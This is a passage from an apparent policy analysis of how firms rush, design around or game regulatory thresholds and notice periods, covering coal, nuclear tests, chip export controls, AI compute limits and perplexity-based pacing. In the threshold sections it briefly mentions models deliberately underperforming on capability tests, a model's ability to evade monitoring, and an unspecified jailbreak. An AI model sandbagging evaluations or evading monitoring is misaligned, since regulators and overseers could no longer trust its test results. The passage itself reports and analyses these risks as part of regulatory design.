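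In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) ran what they believe was the first test of the theory against real data. They studied the US Acid Rain Program, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law on 15 November 1990. The program capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, at 263 of the dirtiest generating units from January 1995 and at most others from 2000.

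The theory predicted that between 1990 and 1995 coal would become cheaper, power stations would burn more of it, and the coal would become dirtier, since owners of high-sulphur coal had the most to lose from waiting. Di Maria and colleagues tested each prediction using records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. For the last two, they compared the plants facing the 1995 deadline with plants in the same states that already had to meet older federal limits.

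Coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the going price instead of signing long contracts, cost about 9 per cent less in 1990–92 than in 1987–89. The discount for high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40 per cent. Part of the overall price drop came from including 1988, when coal was unusually expensive. Without that year, the drop shrinks from 14 cents per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) to about 8 or 9 cents. There was also no unaffected coal market to compare with, so something other than the new law may have pushed prices down.

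Cheaper coal did not lead to more burning overall. Plants facing the 1995 deadline bought no more coal, measured by heat content, than the comparison plants. But among the plants facing the deadline, those that got more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by around 14 to 17 per cent relative to the rest. So the green paradox seems to have occurred where plants were free to respond to the price. Most were not, because coal contracts lasted about ten years on average and the spot market accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of transactions.

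Power stations also had little to gain by rushing. A haulage firm can buy trucks before a rule begins and use them for years afterwards, but a power station can't make next year's electricity this year. Many coal plants already ran day and night at close to full capacity, and they produced what their state's customers needed. Burning more coal after the announcement couldn't earn a plant a bigger emissions allowance either, because the law based allowances on fuel use in 1985–87, before the government had proposed the programme.

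The third prediction was wrong. From 1991, the plants facing the deadline bought cleaner coal on the spot market than the comparison plants, although high-sulphur coal had become relatively cheaper. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of people using the lead time to comply early. The effect was strongest in states where regulators made power companies submit their compliance plans for approval before 1995. Di Maria and colleagues write that companies there "seem to have played it safe" and reduced the sulphur in their coal.

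Falling rail charges may have helped too, because they made low-sulphur coal from the western states affordable further east. Di Maria and colleagues allowed for rail prices in their calculations, but complying early must have been easier when the cleaner coal was getting cheaper every year.

Requiring a plan before the application date seems like an easy addition to a rule. It gives a company something to do during the lead time and shows the regulator early on which companies are waiting. However, the evidence comes from states that may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the plans caused the switch.

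### Nuclear tests before treaty limits

Governments have also faced such deadlines. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974 to ban underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT). The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, so each side could still carry out larger tests for almost 21 months.

The Soviet Union and the United States both had reasons to carry out large tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet weapons and defence ministries had wanted permission for one or two tests of more than a megaton and three or four of 500 kilotons. A former US official told Timerbaev that the American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with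 the Soviet foreign minister, and President Nixon then talked the Soviet leaders down to 150 in Moscow.

On the other hand, Timerbaev writes that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads and had much less need for very large tests. This made the limit easier to accept, and it would also have left fewer tests worth rushing. Between 1969 and 1973 the Soviet Union carried out 18 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States, according to press reports, carried out seven. At that pace, the two countries would have carried out about six and two or three such tests, respectively, in the 21 months before the limit, even without rushing.

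Counting the actual tests against that baseline is hard because Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, give the size of many American tests only as between 20 and 200 kilotons, a range that includes sizes both above and below the limit. A regulator who wants to know later whether people rushed needs records precise enough to show whether each case was above or below the threshold.

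The treaty also shows that a rule can hold without legal force. Neither country ratified it for many years, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit in the meantime. The limit didn't cover explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, so a country could have disguised a weapons test as one of these. To close this gap, the two sides spent another year and a half negotiating a second treaty, which set the same 150-kiloton limit for individual peaceful explosions.

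Norris and Cochran describe a more obvious rush a decade earlier. The United States carried out 98 nuclear tests in 1962, its highest total for any year and more than double its average for the 1960s. They attribute this to the expected ban on testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. The ban had no date yet in 1962, so this rush happened without an announcement.

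The figure of 98 probably overstates the effect, because the United States had a backlog after suspending testing from late 1958 until September 1961, and many of the 1962 tests took place underground, where the ban would not apply. After November 1962 the country moved almost all its testing underground, months before the treaty required it, so American officials rushed and then complied early within about a year.

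### Which conditions AI developers meet

A long lead time did not by itself cause much rushing in any of these cases. Truck buyers had six years' notice but acted only in the last few months, while North Carolina landowners took just a few months to drain as much wetland as they would normally drain in years. Notice has to be long enough for people to act, but beyond that its length matters less than other factors.

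The most important factor is probably whether an early action keeps its value after the rule begins. A truck with an old engine stays exempt for as long as it runs, and a felled pine forest won't attract woodpeckers for decades, but extra electricity generated in 1994 gave a power company no benefit in 1995. Spare capacity comes next. Truck makers could raise output by a fifth, but many coal plants were already running near full capacity. The cost of hurrying can outweigh both factors. It stopped the Memphis dealer, while the timber owners were encouraged to act because they faced no such cost.

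By these standards, chips are the part of AI most like trucks, because a buyer can stockpile them and use them for years. Training runs are more like nuclear tests, because the developer keeps the results and a later rule cannot take away what it learned. Whether finishing a run early helps a developer escape a rule depends on which date the rule uses. The exemption in the EU's AI Act depends on when a model reached the market, so a company that rushed to finish training in July 2025 but kept the model on its own servers did not qualify by finishing early. A rule that exempted every model trained before a certain day would give developers a much stronger reason to rush training.

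AI developers are only partly in the position of truck buyers who rushed to buy before new rules took effect. The EU's exemption for models already on sale is temporary, and leading developers have little capacity left to speed up releases. A small vendor with a finished product and few other releases planned is closer to the truck buyers' position.

| What encourages rushing | Evidence from other industries | AI models on sale | Chips | Training runs |
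|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result keeps its value after the date | Trucks lasted for years; power stations couldn't store electricity | Partly, since models go out of date quickly | Yes, for several years | Yes, the developer keeps the trained model |
| The rule exempts what already exists | Older trucks were exempt for good | Yes in the EU, for two years | Yes, if the rule only limits new purchases | Not in the EU, unless the model is also on the market |
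| There is spare capacity | Truck makers raised output by 20 to 23 per cent; many coal plants were nearly full | Little at the leading companies, more at small vendors | Only if makers can supply more | Only if the developer delays other work on the same computers |
| Hurrying is cheap | Early cutting could raise timber income; unsold trucks cost dealers money | Rarely for leading companies, because faults are costly | Yes if the buyer can use the chips at once, no if they sit idle | Rarely, because the developer gives up later improvements in method |
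| Notice is long enough to act | A few months were enough to drain wetlands | Yes, if the product is nearly ready | Yes, if notice is longer than the delivery time | Yes, if notice is longer than the run and its preparation |

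## Choosing a threshold that is hard to stay just below

A developer that can't release a product before a rule takes effect may still be able to design it to fall outside the rule. When the threshold is published in advance, developers know exactly how small a product has to be to stay exempt, and they have time to redesign it.

French labour law is a well-measured example. For years, a French firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and draw up a formal plan before dismissing ten or more people. A firm with 49 employees was exempt. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees, dropped abruptly at 50 and stayed lower than expected among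 larger firms. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

Garicano and colleagues estimated from the size of these distortions that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

Some of these firms may have under-reported their headcount rather than limited it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, found that the bulge was clear in self-reported headcounts but mostly disappeared in headcounts that the authorities calculated from payroll records. A regulator that relies on companies' own figures should expect some companies to stay below a threshold and others to falsely report that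 they do.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest AI case is the US government's October 2022 restriction on selling chips to China, which covered chips that exceeded two limits at once. The first limit was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the connections between chips. Connection speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

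A chip had to reach both limits to be restricted, so Nvidia only needed to get below one. Within about a month it was offering the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and its computing power unchanged. It later offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer and much faster H100. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

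In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test. The new rule restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance density (score divided by chip area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or higher, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many small, powerful chips.

| Chip | Performance score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Restricted by the 2022 test | Restricted by the 2023 test |
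|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. The rule had a lower band, in which sellers had to notify the government, that started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a performance density between 1.6 and 3.2, and at 1,600 for denser ones. The H20 had a density of about 2.9 and scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it could move data in and out of memory faster, which helps when a finished model is answering questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 too, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

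The government had slowed the chip's connections, the part that good software could best compensate for. This still limited what buyers could do, but skilled engineers could work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it limited how many machines each piece of data had to reach and arranged the work so that chips could compute while exchanging results.

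The level of a limit matters as well as its form. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that proposed changes to the American controls could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If the best unrestricted chip is nearly as good as buyers need, a chipmaker has little reason to design chips to get around the rule.

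### Compute thresholds in law

For AI models, the main thresholds are totals of training compute. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10²⁶. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two state laws with an Illinois law.

A developer can't avoid the EU or California threshold by splitting its training into stages, because both count later training by the same company towards the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

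The one-third rule exempts thousands of small firms that adapt existing models, but its limit rises with the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company can use up to 10²⁵ to modify it before the rule applies. If the original took 10²⁶, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the amount that triggers the heaviest duties for a model trained from scratch. The original provider still has duties for the original model, but it may know nothing about the modified one.

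The Commission's 30 per cent margin of error also gives developers some room to choose a low estimate. A run that used 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be reported as 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

### How capability rises below the line

Designing a chip to fall below a limit usually makes it worse at something, but a developer can often stay below a compute threshold and still get a better model.

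One way is to use more computing when the model answers. Generating a token takes roughly 2 × P operations, where P is the number of parameters in use. V3 uses 37 billion, so a 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times higher, and the answer is often much better. None of this computing counts as training. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU threshold may therefore miss the real source of such a model's ability unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute used for training" quite broadly.

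Further training counts towards the threshold, but a small amount can improve a model a lot. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 and roughly another 147,000, or 5 per cent more, to turn it into the reasoning model R1. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39 per cent to 80 per cent, although some of that gain came from R1 writing much longer answers. OpenAI took a similar approach on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of gains to the later training.

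A small model can also learn from a larger model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from another company. The model scored 47 per cent on the same competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The EU's count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was meant to close this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

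Training methods also improve for everyone. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. On that trend, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. A rule announced two years before it applies may therefore miss models as capable as the ones that worried its drafters. However, training runs are also getting larger, which brings more models over the threshold.

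### Whether developers are avoiding these thresholds

Some very capable models fall below the thresholds. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. The disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, guesses that several Opus models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP and that the larger Mythos and Fable models exceed it.

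So several of the year's leading models may be too small to count as frontier models in California. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under the law, since training one model above the threshold is enough, but the duties tied to releasing a frontier model may not apply to its smaller models.

None of this shows that developers are avoiding the thresholds, and there is no public evidence that any developer has cut a training run short to stay below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's statement that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ is evidence against avoidance, because a company designing around the threshold would probably stop just below it. Developers also have a commercial reason to train efficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find good training methods before they commit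 to a big run. It adds that xAI's Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals, despite being trained on more data than any earlier model.

Compliance also costs the largest companies too little to justify weakening a model. Any developer avoiding the EU threshold is more likely to be a smaller one whose next model would otherwise land slightly above 10²⁵. There are not yet enough cases or precise enough figures in AI to test statistically for clustering.

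The threshold can fail even if nobody tries to avoid it. If ordinary progress lets developers build dangerous models below the threshold, the regulator will miss them.

### Other things to measure

A regulator can choose a measure that is more expensive to reduce, or one closer to what it fears.

| Measure | How a developer could stay below it | What that would cost the developer | Known before training? |
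|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better methods, distillation, more computing at the time of use | Often little | Yes |
| Capability tests | Build a weaker model, or hide what the model can do | A worse product, unless it hides the ability successfully | No |
| Company revenue | Sell less, or sell later | Usually far more than complying | Roughly |

Capability tests measure the danger most directly. If a developer responds by making a model less able to help build a biological weapon, the rule has worked. The European Commission can already designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, even when it falls below the compute threshold. Caputo expects that threshold to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests, because regulators with few staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine. Tests also give less advance notice than compute does,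 and developers or models may deliberately underperform on them, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

Revenue is probably the hardest measure to game. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A company is unlikely to turn away $100 million in sales to avoid writing a safety framework. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train an extremely capable model before selling anything, and the heavier duties would not apply to it. The test also relies on the previous year's revenue, and AI can change a lot in a year.

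Combining measures can help, but the result depends largely on whether the rule joins them with "and" or "or". The 2022 chip rule used "and", so Nvidia escaped it by reducing whichever quantity was easier to reduce. California's heavier duties also use "and", so a company can avoid them by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. The EU uses "or", since a model can qualify through either its compute or a Commission decision. An "or" rule is harder to avoid but catches more harmless products, so the regulator needs a quick way to exempt them. A sensible AI rule would cover any model that exceeds a threshold for either compute or capability score, and would exempt small companies only from the paperwork.

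A threshold that an agency can change is harder to design around, because a product built to fit today's number may not fit next year's. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government had been slower with the A800 and H800, which were on the market for months before it acted.

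Frequent changes make it harder for honest developers to plan, and ease of planning was the main attraction of using compute. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by announcing in advance how the threshold will change. But a compute threshold that followed Epoch AI's estimate would have to fall sixfold every year to keep covering the same level of capability. If it started at 10²⁶, it would fall below DeepSeek-V3's total training compute within two years, and it would soon cover university projects. Updates can correct a threshold that is slightly out of date, but they can't keep compute a good measure of capability for long.

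### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something else. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test document, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The average loss over N tokens is

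L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct token one chance in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower number. Researchers measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

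Perplexity fixes one flaw of compute as a threshold. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a sixth of the compute, its compute total falls but its perplexity doesn't change. However, perplexity doesn't capture changes made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly every other model until late 2025.

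Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the release of the data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He used OpenAI's models to illustrate the gap between prediction and capability. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

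| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

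Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a company could adjust its training so that the loss figure gets worse but the model does not. He also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

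Kaplan works for a competitor and the capability scores are Anthropic's own, but independent analysts agree with much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing one, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but other changes are harder to classify. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time, even if doing so also worsens the score.

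Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect an auditor to notice flagrant gaming after reading the training code and data and giving the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Developers could then tighten the standard.

It is uncertain how much such a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among models anyone can download, capability at a constant perplexity rose about half as fast as it did among the best of these models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over directly, partly because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put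 more effort into everything else.

Kaplan would measure three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies, since many of these models never reach the public. This is more work than checking one number, but it would be much harder for a developer to keep all the figures low without building a weaker model. For now, the companies' loss figures aren't comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve that fairly easily by building a shared set of test documents.

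## Deciding how much notice to give

A regulator who has decided what to measure must still choose how much notice to give. Long notice gives companies time to hire people and change how they work, but also time to stockpile whatever the rule will restrict. The best evidence on this trade-off in AI comes from US controls on chip sales to China. Chips can be stored for years, and since 2022 Chinese buyers have had good reason to expect that more kinds would soon be restricted.

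### Stockpiling before the chip controls

The most powerful AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data very quickly. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been buying more of it from Samsung since early that year. The United States had not announced any restriction. Reuters had reported a week earlier that one was coming, but the buying had started months before that, and the rule came only in December. The companies were acting on rumours or on their own guesses about what the US government would do next.

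According to one unnamed source, China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. That figure doesn't show how much of the buying was stockpiling, because there is no earlier share to compare it with and Huawei was using the memory in its own AI chips at the time. Samsung was also the obvious supplier for Chinese firms, since one of the two other makers, Micron, had stopped selling this memory to China and the other, SK Hynix, had sold out for the year.

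The largest reported rush was for Nvidia's H20, the chip designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban. The figure came from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the orders. Nvidia's sales of all products in China were $17 billion over the previous year.

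News of the possible ban had come from another leak, in January. But the Chinese company DeepSeek also became famous that month, and Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* attributed the surge in orders to companies rushing to adopt its models. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from the totals.

Buyers who order early may also not receive everything they ordered before a rule takes effect. Reuters saw a notice in which H3C, a large Chinese server maker, told clients that its H20 stock was nearly gone and that it would serve the most profitable customers first. (H3C later denied issuing it.) When the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April, buyers had only the chips that Nvidia had already shipped.

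Official figures show no obvious rush by Chinese buyers for American chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) puts US exports of this equipment to China at $6.8 billion in 2021, $5.1 billion in 2022, $4.4 billion in 2023 and $4.2 billion in 2024. If Chinese factories had stocked up heavily before the controls of October 2022, that year's total would probably not have fallen by a quarter. But annual totals can hide a rush lasting a few months, and these exclude American machines sold through other countries. They also exclude Dutch and Japanese machines, so they can't show whether Chinese factories rushed to buy before the Dutch government's own restrictions.

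The Congressional Research Service nevertheless thinks stockpiling is possible under the controls. Officials take a long time to write a rule, and firms can often tell that one is coming. Once it applies, the government may issue general licences that let some sales continue for a while. China has also made it easier to buy ahead. When it approved a takeover by Nvidia in 2020, one condition was that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of the company's processors.

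### Rules that apply at once

One way to counter stockpiling is to give no notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement on the day it arrives, with no chance for the public to comment first. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

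BIS can also issue a general rule that takes effect immediately. It did so in January 2025, when it required chip manufacturers to make more checks on their customers. Some parts of the rule had two weeks' grace, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rule is still in force.

The AI diffusion rule, published the day before, was much more ambitious and gave companies more time. It sorted countries into three groups and set licence requirements for advanced chips and for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. It would have capped the total computing power that companies in the large middle group could import.

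The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days from publication, to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026, 365 days from publication, to comply with some provisions on data centres. Comments were also due by 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's client alert *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), so BIS left itself no time to correct mistakes that companies pointed out at the end of the comment period before most of the rule applied.

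This was an awkward length of notice for chips. Exporters could ship to the middle group of countries under the old rules for four months, which was plenty of time to build a large stockpile there if suppliers had stock. It was also long enough for a new government to abandon the rule. President Trump took office five days after publication, and on 13 May, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

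GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still on the books a year later because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. It also held that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The companies that waited had guessed correctly, as had those that waited on the EU's high-risk duties.

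A rule that takes effect immediately won't necessarily last either. On 30 September 2025 BIS, without warning, extended its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, which in effect gave companies about a year's notice. Miller Chevalier called the pause a "valuable window" for exporters to examine who owned their customers. A blacklisted firm could have used the same window to sell enough of a subsidiary to bring its stake down to 49 per cent.

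### Why surprise wears off

A sudden ban catches buyers without a stockpile only if they didn't expect it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability h each month that a ban will arrive without warning. Holding a chip before it is needed costs a share s of its price each month, because the buyer's money is tied up and the chip is getting older. If the buyer will need the chip in k months, buying it today adds sk to the cost. Waiting carries a risk of 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ that the ban comes first. If going without the chip would cost the buyer as much as the chip itself, it should buy today when

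1 − (1 − h)ᵏ > sk

Suppose s is 3 per cent. If the monthly chance of a ban is 2 per cent, the buyer never stockpiles. If it is 5 per cent, the buyer should stockpile 23 months' supply. If the government instead announces a certain ban for a fixed date, the buyer should have about 33 months' supply by that date. These numbers are invented, and few suppliers could fill such orders. Still, the example shows that surprise works very well against buyers who think a ban unlikely, and loses much of its advantage once they think it fairly likely.

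By 2024 Chinese buyers had seen the United States tighten its chip controls in October 2022 and October 2023, so it is not surprising that they began hoarding memory before anyone had published a rule. A leak has the same effect as a rise in h, so a government that plans to act suddenly should publish as soon as it can after deciding. A long internal debate that reaches the newspapers is probably worse than an open announcement, because buyers who follow the leaks can stockpile while companies that want to comply still have no text to work from.

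Sudden rules also catch companies whose compliance departments aren't ready. In 2020 BIS extended its controls to some foreign products made for Huawei with American technology. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch kept supplying Huawei without the licences they now needed, and in June 2026 BIS fined the company about $36 million. According to Miller Chevalier, which quotes BIS, Bosch's small export-controls team "did not have sufficient expertise or resources" to handle the new rule. More notice might have helped, although a company that neglects a rule already in force may well have neglected a warning too.

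### The order against Anthropic's models

The most dramatic unannounced intervention in AI so far targeted models already on the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded version sold to the public. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

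The two sides disagree about how much of a surprise this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown the government a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that could help make a cyberweapon. In his account, which Rozenshtein presents alongside the company's, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company believed the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a private warning, but its customers and competitors still had no notice.

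The government reversed itself less than three weeks after the letter. On 26 June it let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic began offering Fable 5 to the public again on 1 July.

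Critics with very different views on AI regulation objected to the lack of a published standard. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose licensing AI models, wrote in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (Chilson and Thierer, 2026) that repeated unexplained orders "will make companies slow-walk new models". A developer that doesn't know what might trigger a recall can't test for it, so the only sure protection is not to release. ARI, an advocacy group that wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, said the order did not follow a clear process applied consistently across the industry. Anthropic, which also accepts that the government should have this power, argued that applying the same standard to the leading companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

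Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported a related complaint from customers, that businesses can't depend on a model the government might switch off. It also reported concern that the same could happen to models from OpenAI and Google. A business with these worries might pay for a second supplier or put off using the newest models.

So far, companies show little sign of holding back releases. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order and released it generally on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week. The government's request for a staggered release may have delayed OpenAI very little, because the company had said that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before the full launch.

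A few weeks is a short test, and these models were nearly finished when the letter arrived. The effect Chilson and Thierer predict would show up later and be hard to see, because companies rarely announce decisions not to release something. Withholding a model might not make anyone safer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restricting a model just before release doesn't slow the development of more powerful ones. The developer can also keep using the unreleased model internally.

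A government has a reasonable case for acting suddenly when a model turns out to be dangerous. If the US government had announced in June that it would cut off foreign access in August, anyone who wanted to misuse the jailbreak would have had two months to do so. That justifies keeping a particular order secret until it is issued, but not keeping the criteria secret. A restaurant owner doesn't know when the health inspector will come but can read the hygiene rules. The government could have published in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead it to withdraw a model, who would check the evidence and how a company could appeal. It could still have sent the letter without warning.

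### What has to exist before companies can comply

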